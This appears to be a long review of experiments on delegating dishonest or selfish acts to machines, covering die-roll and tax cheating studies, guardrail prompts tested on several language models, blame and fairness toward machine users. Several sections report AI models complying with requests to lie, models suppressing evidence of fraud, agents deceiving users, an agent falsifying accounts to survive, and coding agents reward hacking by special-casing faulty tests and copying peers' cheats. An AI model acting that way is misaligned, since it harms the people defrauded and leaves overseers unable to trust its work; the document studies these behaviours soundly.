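People in the 2022 experiment seem to have had mixed motives when they programmed their agents. About 31% of the customised agents always paid a fair share of 2 units. Another 41% were set to pay more when the others paid less, which protects the group from failure but also saves the owner money when others are generous. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe this kind of strategy as mostly selfish when people use it in person, because those players do only what they need to and are happy to let others pay.

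Reaching the target doesn't show that a group was fair, either. If three of the six players pay 4 units every round and the other three pay nothing, the account reaches exactly 120. The group counts as a success, although the three who paid end up with nothing and the others each keep all 40 of their units.

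## Will a machine carry out a request that a person would refuse?

A dishonest request does no harm until an agent carries it out. The number of dishonest acts is therefore the number of tasks people delegate, multiplied by the share of requests that are dishonest and by the share of dishonest requests that agents carry out.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town have accountants do their taxes, and one in five asks the accountant to hide income. Suppose also that accountants comply with 26% of these requests and tax software complies with 61%, which are the rates from an experiment described below. The town gets 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.26 = 52 false returns with accountants, and 122 if all 1,000 people switch to software. If the software is so cheap that another 2,000 people start using it, the total reaches 366. The clients are no less honest than before, since one in five still asks.

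Köbis and colleagues argue that dishonest acts will increase merely because machines make delegation more frequent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* also predicts an increase, because developers currently design AI systems to please the user. But the 2,000 newcomers used to fill in their own returns, and some of them presumably cheated. If 5% did, as in the die-roll studies, the town already had another 100 false returns, so the real increase is from 152 to 366. If 12% did, switching to software made no difference, because 0.20 × 0.61 is also about 12%. More delegation adds dishonest acts only if people would otherwise have done the task more honestly, or not at all.

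Machines may also make cheating easier to prove. Köbis and colleagues mention that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The gardener's typed instruction to "leave out the cash" may stay in a log for years, while a remark to her accountant leaves no record.

### The same instructions for people and machines

To measure compliance, Köbis and colleagues took the instructions that principals had written for the die-roll task and gave them to 975 people and to GPT-4. Each person received four instructions, one at a time, and reported ten rolls for each. GPT-4 received a description of the task, including what the principal could earn, and handled each instruction five times. Both the people and GPT-4 could refuse to cheat by reporting the rolls honestly.

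The researchers paid the human agents to comply. For one of the four instructions, picked at random, an agent earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted. If the principal wanted ten 6s, a compliant agent earned 50 cents. An honest agent earned 10 cents, because only two of the ten rolls were 6s. Refusing cost the agent 40 cents if that instruction was picked, or 10 cents on average.

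Machine agents carried out about 95% of the requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out about 40%. About half of the human agents reported honestly instead.

Principals might have worded their requests differently for machines, so the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions written for the other, without revealing the intended reader. Machines still complied with requests written for people, and many people still refused requests written for machines, so the wording doesn't explain the gap.

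The tax task gives a more complicated picture. Another 869 people acted as agents, and the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues gives the full breakdown:

| What the principal wanted | Agent | Declared all income | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest report (1,083 requests) | Human | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| | Machine | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| Part of the income declared (162) | Human | 57% | 41% | 2% |
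| | Machine | 61% | 30% | 8% |
| Nothing declared (145) | Human | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| | Machine | 35% | 4% | 61% |

When principals wanted to declare no income, machines carried out the request more than twice as often as people did. But people and machines were equally likely to report honestly, each doing so 35% of the time. Most of the people who didn't fully comply still lied, but hid only part of the income.

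Some of these human agents may have been looking for a compromise between the principal and the Red Cross, while others may have been guessing. The researchers divided possible incomes into six ranges and paid agents for matching the principal's intention, so an agent who wasn't sure what a vague instruction meant had some reason to choose a middle range.

Applying these percentages to all 1,390 requests gives about 110 reports of zero income, the biggest lie in this task, from machines and about 50 from people. Machines made fewer false reports overall, about 220 compared with about 270 from people, mainly because human agents under-reported more often when the principal wanted an honest report. Some of those under-reports were probably mistakes.

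It is also unclear how well these human agents represent real accountants. They risked a few cents by refusing and nothing by complying, whereas a real accountant could lose a client by refusing or a licence by complying.

### Telling the machine not to cheat

Köbis and colleagues then tested whether a guardrail, here a short message added to the model's instructions, would make machines refuse. They used the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Without a guardrail, Llama complied with 79% of the requests to cheat fully on die rolls, and the others with 98%.

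One message was a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity. The researchers had GPT-4 write it by condensing the stated values of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Another was a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The strictest was "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

They put each message either at the system level, in the standing instructions that a company gives a model and that users don't see, or at the user level, at the end of the principal's own instructions.

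GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, became mostly honest with every message, wherever it was placed. The other three still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the principal's instructions. A prohibition placed there worked best overall, cutting the odds that a model would comply by more than 99%. It isn't clear why GPT-4 was easier to influence. Köbis and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained newer models more strongly to please users, but one older model isn't enough to establish a trend.

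In the tax task, the models complied less often to begin with, possibly because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing. The user-level prohibition again worked best, cutting the odds of compliance by 94%. Here, the milder user-level messages also made three of the four models mostly honest. A system-level reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no clear effect.

Köbis and colleagues find this discouraging, because the most effective guardrail is also the hardest to use widely. A company can easily put one general message in front of every conversation, but it would struggle to foresee every lie and write a prohibition for each. A person who wants to cheat wouldn't add one voluntarily either. The problem is smaller for a company that sells only tax software than for one that sells a general-purpose assistant, because the tax software company knows roughly which lies its customers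 will want to tell and can add the prohibition automatically.

### What newer models do

All four models are obsolete, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test with 2026 models. But more recent studies of related questions suggest that compliance depends heavily on the model and on how serious and how open the request is.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports what 16 models did when told to protect a company's profits by suppressing evidence of fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the trials, and seven did so consistently. The four that resisted were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had complied with 98% of the requests to lie about die rolls, so a model that readily tells small lies for its user may still refuse to cover up a violent crime. The researchers developed the scenario by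 testing it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it may lead to cover-ups more often than ordinary office work would.

*SciIntBench* (2026) found a different pattern for requests to break the norms of scientific research. Models usually refused openly improper requests from users who seemed naive or misguided, but many refused less often when the user was deliberately looking for a shortcut. They also refused less often as the requests became more covert. People often hint at what they want, as some principals did in the die-roll task, so a model that refuses "report all 6s" may still act on "I wouldn't mind earning a bit more".

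Indirect evidence suggests that models agree to small lies more easily than large ones. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models judge moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale and then showed them an argument for a different answer. The models moved readily towards answers close to their own but mostly resisted distant ones. When the suggested answer was at least four points away, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not adopt it in any of 157 trials. Newer models accepted suggestions over a wider range than older ones, but their resistance rose more sharply beyond that range. If requests work the same way, a newer model might refuse to declare zero income but agree to understate it slightly. However, Wang and Koch tested opinions, and a model's opinion about a dilemma may differ from what it does when a user gives it a task.

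### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values include honesty about what the model knows and does, and minimizing harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

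A model can't be both faithful to the user and honest when the user wants it to lie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the top-level rules, which users can't override, put more emphasis on not breaking the law than they did in the previous version. On that reading, a model should refuse to leave the gardener's $3,000 off her tax return. The die-roll task is harder to classify because inflating a roll probably breaks no law, so the answer depends more on how the model interprets honesty when it reports for someone else.

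Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. A model that may not falsify a report therefore shouldn't have another agent falsify it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) similarly calls for a model that is helpful while avoiding "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive" actions.

These documents describe the companies' aims, and their models may fall short. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says OpenAI has stated that its current models don't yet fully meet the new Spec. The rules therefore can't replace a new compliance test.

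### Cheating that nobody requested

An agent can also cheat even when its principal doesn't want it to, so an honest principal may end up with a dishonest result. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms that were supposed to maximize profit and urged drivers to move elsewhere, which created an artificial shortage and raised prices. A manager could set a profit goal without intending to create a shortage.

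Agents may also deceive the people they work for. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) disrupted the working environments of 11 agents and found deception in all of them, although no user had encouraged it. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) examines a case closer to the tax task. The researchers had an agent prepare a company's financial reports for five years, told it that its survival was at stake and that hardly anyone would monitor its work on the data, and then checked whether it falsified the accounts. They asked only for ordinary reports, so any pressure to falsify them came from the situation.

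Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives much more detail about when agents cheat without being asked to. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave coding agents problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit the correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer it expected. The instructions always forbade this kind of cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

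Most of the experiments used a model called gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

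Once agents could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission. In support of this, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the same cheat had an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But most agents still copied the cheat. It also shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, and they can use that method whether or not they think it is allowed.

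Cheating among AI agents is hard to contain just by catching it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it also cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When the record held one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, where the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

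Behavior here also varies greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, because another study found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

These rates probably aren't a good guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and none of the problems could be passed honestly. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new problems. In networks of 256 agents, it reached 30% on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

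Even so, Vaid's agents cheated in exactly the way that a specific, strongly worded rule prohibited. A similar rule had been the best guardrail in the die-roll task, but such rules apparently work much less well when something else in the agent's surroundings suggests that cheating is acceptable.

Unrequested cheating can also add up quickly, because most requests are honest. If 20 of 100 tax clients asked the software to hide income and it complied with 61% of those requests, it would produce about 12 false returns. If it also cheated for 7% of the other 80 clients, it would produce about 6 more. At 33%, it would produce about 26 more, over twice as many as the 12 from dishonest requests. The 7% and 33% come from Vaid's coding problems and aren't predictions about tax software.

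Human agents also sometimes file a false report when asked for an honest one, though these may be mistakes. In the tax task, this happened with about 10% of honest requests to people and about 6% of those to machines. So if the gardener's return leaves out $3,000, that alone doesn't prove she wanted to cheat, and a tax inspector would have to see the instructions she typed.

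## How do others judge and treat someone who acts through a machine?

People behave decently partly because of how they expect others to react. In Bartling and Fischbacher's study, many people handed a choice to someone else when they could be punished for making it themselves. Delegating to a machine could soften others' reactions if they blame people less for what their software does. The other party may also feel less need to be fair or honest with someone who acts through a program.

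### Does a machine take the blame?

After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, Lufthansa's ticket prices jumped, and Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority said, "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Feier, Gogoll and Uhl tested whether that is true in *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021).

They had 149 participants at a German university solve ten picture puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. One answer, picked at random, decided whether somebody else got a bonus. For about half of the participants the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could also raise or lower the pay of whoever was responsible for their own bonus, by up to 40 units (€4). They did this by the strategy method, naming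 an amount for each case:

| Average reward, in units | Used own answers | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Success, human agent available | 20.28 | 20.94 |
| Success, machine agent available | 23.78 | 27.00 |
| Failure, human agent available | 7.29 | 8.26 |
| Failure, machine agent available | 8.53 | 12.96 |

After a failure, people who had used the machine got 4.43 units (44 cents) more than people who had failed on their own. Chance would produce a difference that big about once in 24 tries. For people who had used a human agent, the difference was 0.97 units, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that principals can shift blame to a machine but not to a person.

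The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. The extra reward for using the machine was statistically significant after a failure but not after a success, which doesn't establish that the two effects differ. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that chance would produce a gap this large between them about one time in five. After a success, people who used the machine got 3.22 units more, nearly as much as the extra reward after a failure. That increase could also be chance, but participants may simply have approved of using the machine, whatever the outcome.

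The failures were also honest mistakes, from which the principal gained nothing. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, when a human agent made a selfish choice that also paid the principal, the agent took most of the punishment. In the present experiment, a human agent gave the principal almost no protection. People apparently treat a wrong answer differently from a selfish choice, so this experiment can't show whether a machine would protect a principal who had profited.

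Participants didn't seem to use the machine to avoid blame. About 56% delegated to it and 46% to a person, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who thought they had made more mistakes were more likely to delegate. But they played only once, and people who saw over many rounds that delegating to a machine protected them from blame might start to take advantage of it.

### Does a machine's advice excuse a selfish act?

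*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examines acts that people had clearly profited from. Its experiment concerns advice, which differs from delegation because the person advised still makes the choice.

Decision makers could take 100 points for themselves, or take 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice from a person or GPT-4 that recommended one of the two options. A separate group of 633 Americans then decided how much to punish the decision makers. Each could spend up to 20 of their own points, and every point spent took three from the decision maker.

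| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be selfish, from an AI | 4.33 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Be generous, from an AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a human or an AI. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a point between the two, which is good evidence that the source hardly matters. When the decision maker followed the advice, evaluators held human advisers slightly more responsible than AI advisers, but they didn't punish accordingly. They couldn't punish the adviser, which may have kept their attention on the person who took the money.

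Punishment was also too mild to make selfishness less profitable than generosity. Without advice, a selfish decision maker lost about 16 points on average and kept 84, while a generous one lost about 6 and kept 54.

People might blame someone less for having a machine carry out a selfish act than for carrying it out personally on a machine's advice. The most direct test would be to repeat Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment with a modern AI system as the agent, but nobody seems to have done this.

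### Who else is there to blame?

A machine can't pay a fine, but other people besides the principal are usually involved, and one of them may be the developer. In the 2026 experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants judged the user of an AI system less harshly when the story also included a developer who had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run any evaluations. Their judgments of the AI barely changed. The company behind a machine may therefore reduce the blame on a principal more than the machine itself does.

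Blame that people first assign to a machine can also shift to its user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the blame for a harm between the AI system, the company that deployed it, the user and the victim, then again among only the last three, since the AI couldn't be liable. Suppose a juror starts with 15% for the AI, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 10% for the victim. If the company had to answer for its AI as it would for an employee, its share would rise to 55%. If the juror instead scaled up the other three shares in proportion, the company would get 47%, the user 41% and the victim 12%, so the user and the victim would each take on some of the AI's blame. One juror gave exactly those final figures.

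### What may a machine do with its principal's money?

Besides assigning blame after an act, people have views about what a machine should do. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate various choices were. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, so they had reason to report what they thought others believed, not just their own opinion.

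In the first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate each of 11 ways to divide £10 was in the dictator game, from giving away nothing to giving away all of it. Half rated the splits as a person's choices, and half as the choices of a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Both groups rated an even split as the most appropriate. But the group judging the model's choices gave lower ratings to the eight splits that left the recipient with £0 to £7.

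The gap was largest when the recipient got £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Neighbouring answers on that scale are 0.67 apart, so it is as if nearly a third of the raters had lowered their answer for the model by one step. The gap was almost as large for the even split, at 0.20, so some raters may dislike leaving such a decision to a machine, however it divides the money. Raters also seem to mind stinginess, because the gap was larger on average for splits that favoured the model's principal than for those that favoured the recipient.

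People judge a principal's machine more harshly here, whereas Feier and colleagues' participants were, if anything, more lenient. The two results may be compatible. A wrong answer to a puzzle is bad luck for a principal who chose a decent tool, but keeping most of the £10 benefits her, and a recipient may suspect that she used the machine to avoid looking greedy. The studies also measured different things, since calling a split inappropriate costs a participant no money.

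In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it would be to refuse each offer in the ultimatum game. They had no clear objection to a model that refused offers on someone's behalf. De Melo and colleagues found that people refuse more low offers when they act through agents, and these judgments suggest that a machine can do this without causing extra offence.

People found it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from the model than from a person, but more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half. A model that gives away 8 of 10 leaves its principal with 2, and a responder who accepts may feel that they are profiting from the machine's mistake. But refusing doesn't help the principal, who then gets nothing. Niszczota and Antoniou note that another recent study, which looked at actual decisions, found the opposite pattern, with people refusing low offers from an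 AI more often and high ones less often. People's judgments about what is appropriate may therefore not predict what they do.

### Do people lie more to a machine?

People may worry less about being judged when they deal with a machine. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) had 468 participants flip a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results over Skype or online. Participants earned 2 Swiss francs for each success they reported, and nobody could check whether the reports were true.

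As with die rolls, the excess over chance shows how much a group lied. Honest flips succeed half the time, so a group that reports success on a share *p* of its flips has lied about a share 2*p* − 1 of its failures. Participants who reported to a recorded voice claimed 60.1% successes, so they lied about roughly 20% of their failures.

| Reported to | Failures misreported |
|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 7.6% |
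| A person, by text chat | 11.8% |
| A recorded voice | 20.2% |
| An online form | 23.4% |

The recording used the experimenters' own voices, so sounding human wasn't enough to keep people honest. The money also came from the same source in every version, and the experimenters always knew who the participants were. The main difference was whether a person was there to hear the report. The extra lies told to machines were mostly implausible, which suggests that participants cared about looking honest to that person. About 21% of those who reported to a machine claimed eight or more successes, compared with 8% of those who reported to a person and the 5.5% expected if everyone were honest. Claims of six or seven successes were about equally common in both groups.

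These percentages are shares of failed coin flips. A summary from the University of Michigan School of Information wrongly reports the combined rates as shares of people, with 9% cheating when paired with a person and 22% when paired with a bot. The share of people who lied at least once could be quite different.

In a second experiment, participants first reported ten flips under identical conditions, then chose whether to report ten more by online form or by call. They split about evenly, but each extra success reported in the first round made a person about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. People who cheat apparently prefer reporting to a machine. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll study, by contrast, people who chose to delegate didn't seem unusually dishonest.

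None of these participants delegated anything, but their behaviour matters to people who do. If the gardener has a chatbot handle refunds for dead plants, some customers who would have been honest with her on the phone may tell the chatbot that healthy plants have died.

In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), a person or a machine verified participants' reports of a private random draw, and false reports carried a heavy fine. Participants cheated by similar amounts with both when they knew the rules for checking. When the rules were unclear, they cheated more with the machine and tended to be either completely honest or as dishonest as possible. A chatbot that explains how it checks refund claims might therefore lose the gardener less money than one that doesn't.

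### Are people less fair to someone who uses a machine?

In de Melo and colleagues' first ticket experiment, proposers offered an average of 7.27 of their 20 tickets to people who answered for themselves and 6.34 to people represented by an agent. If using an agent made no difference, a gap this large would appear in about one in 42 such experiments. The proposers knew that the agent acted for another participant, so they were offering a person less because a program would answer on that person's behalf.

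Responders didn't make the same distinction. In the second experiment, they accepted 50% of low offers from people and 52% of those from agents. de Melo and colleagues suggest that a machine makes people less fair only when it makes the other person seem more distant, and responders in that experiment felt about equally distant from people and agents. Guilt may also help explain why only the offers changed. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people felt less guilty about treating a computer unfairly, but were just as envious when a computer treated them unfairly.

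The same thing happens with language models. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. The experiment always paid the player ChatGPT represented, so treating ChatGPT unfairly cost a real person money.

| What participants did | The other person decided | ChatGPT decided for them |
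|---|---|---|
| Trusted the other side | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperated where selfishness always pays more | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated where it pays only if both do | 76% | 70% |
| Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |

*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports an average loss in expected payoffs of 6%, ranging from 3% to 10% between games. Some of this loss probably comes from doubt rather than indifference. Participants considered ChatGPT less trustworthy and less cooperative than a person, and it makes little sense to cooperate with a partner who won't.

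The drop disappeared when participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. They behaved much as they did towards people, although they expected others to delegate. Perhaps they gave the other player the benefit of the doubt. But participants who couldn't tell made only one choice, whereas those told about the machine's role made one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT, which invites people to treat the two differently. A test in which each participant faced either a known person or a known machine would show how much of the drop comes from asking for both choices.

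### Does it help to know that a person gets the money?

In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments on people's behaviour towards machines and found that 132 left out who gets the machine's earnings. They then ran an experiment with six versions, in which 899 people repeatedly chose between a selfish and a more generous way of dividing money.

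| Who was on the other side | How often people shared |
|---|---|
| A person | 29.9% |
| A machine, earning for another participant | 24.3% |
| A machine, earning for its programmer | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14.5% |
| A machine that kept its earnings | 13.4% |
| A machine whose earnings went to nobody | 9.4% |

When people had no information about who would get the money, they shared about half as often with a machine as with a person. When they knew that a person would get it, that gap shrank by roughly 60%. This fits the ticket and ChatGPT experiments, where people knew that someone was behind the machine but still treated that person somewhat worse.

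People may also avoid thinking about the person behind the machine. Of the participants who got no information, 42% later said they believed that nobody received the money, compared with only 18% of people who got the same instructions but had no money to divide. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that participants believed what made it easier to be selfish. This resembles the dictator games with hidden payoffs, where people did not press the button to reveal the payoffs, except that here participants made a convenient guess. Participants answered after playing, so some may have made this guess only afterwards, to justify what they had done.

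### When a principal gives kind instructions

Someone who tells her agent to be generous can still end up in a less ethical exchange, because she doesn't control how the other side treats her. De Melo and colleagues found that proposers offered 0.83 tickets more when they used an agent, and 0.93 fewer when the responder used one. If the two effects add up, the average offer would be about 6.9 tickets when nobody uses an agent and about 6.8 when both sides do. Proposers' greater generosity when using an agent would then be offset by their lower generosity towards responders who use one. Both effects are uncertain, so the net effect could be somewhat positive or negative.

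The principal does worst when she is the only one with an agent. On the same assumption, she would offer about 7.7 tickets to someone who deals in person, but that person would offer her only about 5.9.

Trust is a bigger problem for the gardener, because people have to decide whether to trust her before they see what her software will do. In the ChatGPT experiment, 12 fewer people in every 100 trusted the other side when the model made its decisions. If the gardener lost the trust of 12 people this way, they wouldn't benefit from her kind instructions, even if her software would have treated them well.

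Telling people that a machine follows its principal's values doesn't seem to be enough to make them more cooperative. In some versions of that experiment, participants answered seven questions about themselves, including whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT used the answers when it decided for them. The other players knew this but were no more cooperative than when the model was not personalised. They may have assumed that the principal was selfish, or doubted that seven answers could represent anyone.

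These encounters were between strangers, so they probably make the problem look worse than it would be for a business with regular customers. A customer whose first refund from the gardener's chatbot went smoothly may trust it more the second time, but may also have learned that nobody checks whether the plant died.

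## Why do the experiments disagree?

People lied more about die rolls when they used a machine, but they often behaved better with one in games about sharing or cooperation. These experiments differ in much more than whether they measure honesty, sharing or cooperation, including who ran them. Köbis and colleagues ran the die-roll and tax experiments, and de Melo and colleagues ran those with tickets, phones and simulated cars. Fernández Domingos and colleagues and Terrucha and colleagues ran the collective-risk games.

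| Task | Virtue measured | Instructions to the machine | When machine users decided | Who loses from selfishness | Does good conduct also pay? | Compared with | Conduct through a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die rolls, rule for each face | Honesty | Exact | Before the rolls | The research budget | No | Reporting in person | Worse |
| Die rolls, examples or dial | Honesty | Loose | Before the rolls | The research budget | No | Reporting in person | Much worse |
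| Taxes | Honesty | Any wording | Knowing their income | The Red Cross | No | Instructing a person | Slightly worse |
| Offering tickets | Fairness | Exact | Before the game | The responder | Only if a refusal hurts the proposer | Offering in person | Slightly better |
| Refusing low offers | Fairness | Exact | Before the offer | Nobody | No | Answering in person | More refusals |
| Selling phones | Fairness | Sample replies | Before bargaining | The buyer | Unclear | Bargaining in person | Tougher |
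| Simulated cars | Cooperation | Exact | Before the drive | The other players | No | Deciding on the way | Better |
| Collective risk, 90% | Cooperation | Ready-made or adjustable agent | Before the game | The group | Yes | Playing in person | Possibly better |
| Collective risk, 50% | Cooperation | Exact | Before the game | The group | Can break even | Playing in person | Mixed |

### Explicitness and timing

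A proposer with an agent had to type the exact number of tickets to offer, while someone using the dial could ask for profit without mentioning a lie. Perhaps people who delegate to a machine behave well only when they have to spell out what it will do.

This explains fairly well which interfaces lead to the most cheating on die rolls, although people cheated about as much with a text box, where they could be vague, as with exact rules. It is much worse at explaining whether people act more or less ethically through a machine than in person. People who wrote rules had to enter every false number themselves, yet they cheated more than people who reported their own rolls. In the 90% collective-risk game, people who picked a ready-made agent didn't have to specify anything, yet their groups seem to have done no worse than groups without agents.

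Deciding in advance can't explain the disagreement by itself either, because almost everyone who used a machine decided in advance, whether they then behaved better or worse. If it were the only cause, it would have to make people fairer but less honest.

De Melo and colleagues explain their results with the theory that people think more abstractly when they decide early, which gives moral principles more weight because they are more abstract than selfish motives. But "tell the truth" is as abstract a principle as "share equally". The theory therefore predicts that people who write die-roll rules in advance will be more honest than people who report each roll, and they were less honest.

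It isn't clear that deciding early makes people fairer. De Melo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, which found that people in ultimatum games offer more and refuse more unfair offers under the strategy method. The survey by Brandts and Charness suggests instead that people refuse and punish less under that method. The large 2026 experiment found no difference in how readily people refused unfair offers.

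No experiment appears to have varied both how explicit people's instructions are and when they decide. Terrucha and colleagues came closest with the 50% collective-risk game, where they varied both delegation and the number of payment options. But people with agents always gave exact instructions, and no group without agents decided in advance.

### Honesty and fairness

The experiments might disagree because machines make it easier to lie but harder to be unfair. The evidence on lying fits this reasonably well, and it isn't limited to dice experiments. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating, Humans More Likely to Engage in Deceptive Techniques* (2020) reports that people with little experience of negotiating were more willing to use deceptive tactics when a virtual agent would negotiate for them. These tactics included overt lies, withholding information and feigning anger.

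The evidence on fairness and cooperation is much less consistent. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* gives early results from four games. Delegating to AI made people more generous in the dictator game but less cooperative in the other three:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does.
- In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player also cooperates, but risky otherwise.
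- In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but doing it alone is better than nobody doing it.

Participants had full control over how the agent behaved, so vague instructions can't explain why they cooperated less. The prisoner's dilemma result is also hard to reconcile with the simulated car experiment, where players faced the same kind of temptation and cooperated more when they programmed their choice. One possible reason is that participants in the four games treated delegation as a way to earn money, since they were more likely to delegate again if it had paid better than playing for themselves.

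Results conflict even among dictator games. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient and let them involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer. Involving it made the experiment take longer, which gave participants a small reason not to. Many thought the AI could take on moral responsibility. These participants delegated to it, acted more in their own interest and felt less moral discomfort. Since they chose to delegate, some of the difference may come from the kind of people they were. But the result suggests that a machine can make it easier to be unfair as well as to lie.

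### Victims and rewards

When people gave instructions in ordinary language, dishonest requests were almost as common in the tax task (22%), where the Red Cross loses money, as in the die-roll task (25%). The gap should be larger if people behave well through machines only when they can see a victim.

This is only a partial test, because people had earned the money themselves and a large charity is less vivid than a single person who gets 4 tickets out of 20. But the other experiments don't give the idea much support either. Lying in a negotiation harms a particular person, and so does refusing to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In both cases people behaved worse, or were more willing to, when they used a machine.

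Self-interest doesn't explain the difference between the good and bad results either. At 90% risk, a selfish player has good reason to pay into the common account, which may help explain why groups with agents did well. But machine users were also more willing to make sacrifices, by leaving a simulated car's air conditioning off in the experiments by de Melo and colleagues and by giving money away in the dictator game that RC Trust describes.

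### How people behaved without a machine

About 95% of the people who reported their own die rolls were honest, so delegating to a machine could have raised honesty only slightly. If delegating with rules had made half of the cheaters honest and corrupted nobody, honesty would have risen from 95% to 97.5%. With about 150 people in each group, Study 1 would probably not have detected that change. The experiment could easily detect harm from delegation but not a benefit. A version with real dice, where people tend to lie more when reporting their own rolls, would be a fairer test.

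Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. People who fill in an unfamiliar form at random make an honest group look less honest and a stingy group look more generous. In the ticket game, people who made offers in person gave away an average of 6.39 of their 20 tickets, while random offers between 0 and 20 would average 10. If about 23% of the people with agents had picked a number at random and the rest had behaved as they would in person, the average would have risen to the 7.22 that de Melo and colleagues found.

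Carelessness can't explain what responders did, though. If some of them had answered at random, the share of low offers they accepted would have moved from 62% towards 50%, but it fell to 39%.

The direct versions also differ in how the other side treats people. Nobody provokes a person who is reporting die rolls, but a player in a group game may see others pay nothing, and someone bargaining in person may face a tough opponent. The Psychologist describes a study in which participants negotiated with a bot and then said how they would behave next time. Facing a competitive bot made them more willing to use deceptive tactics, while facing one that sought consensus made them less willing. Whether the bot was nice or nasty made no difference. USC Viterbi, probably describing the same research, reports that as little as ten minutes of bad experience could make people more willing to deceive.

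People may seem to behave better through machines partly because they program the machines before anyone has annoyed them. This could help explain the results of the group games, but it doesn't fit the ticket games. In those, responders who saw the insulting offer in person were more likely to accept it, perhaps because the tickets in front of them tempted them more than the insult annoyed them.

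### How reviewers explain the conflict

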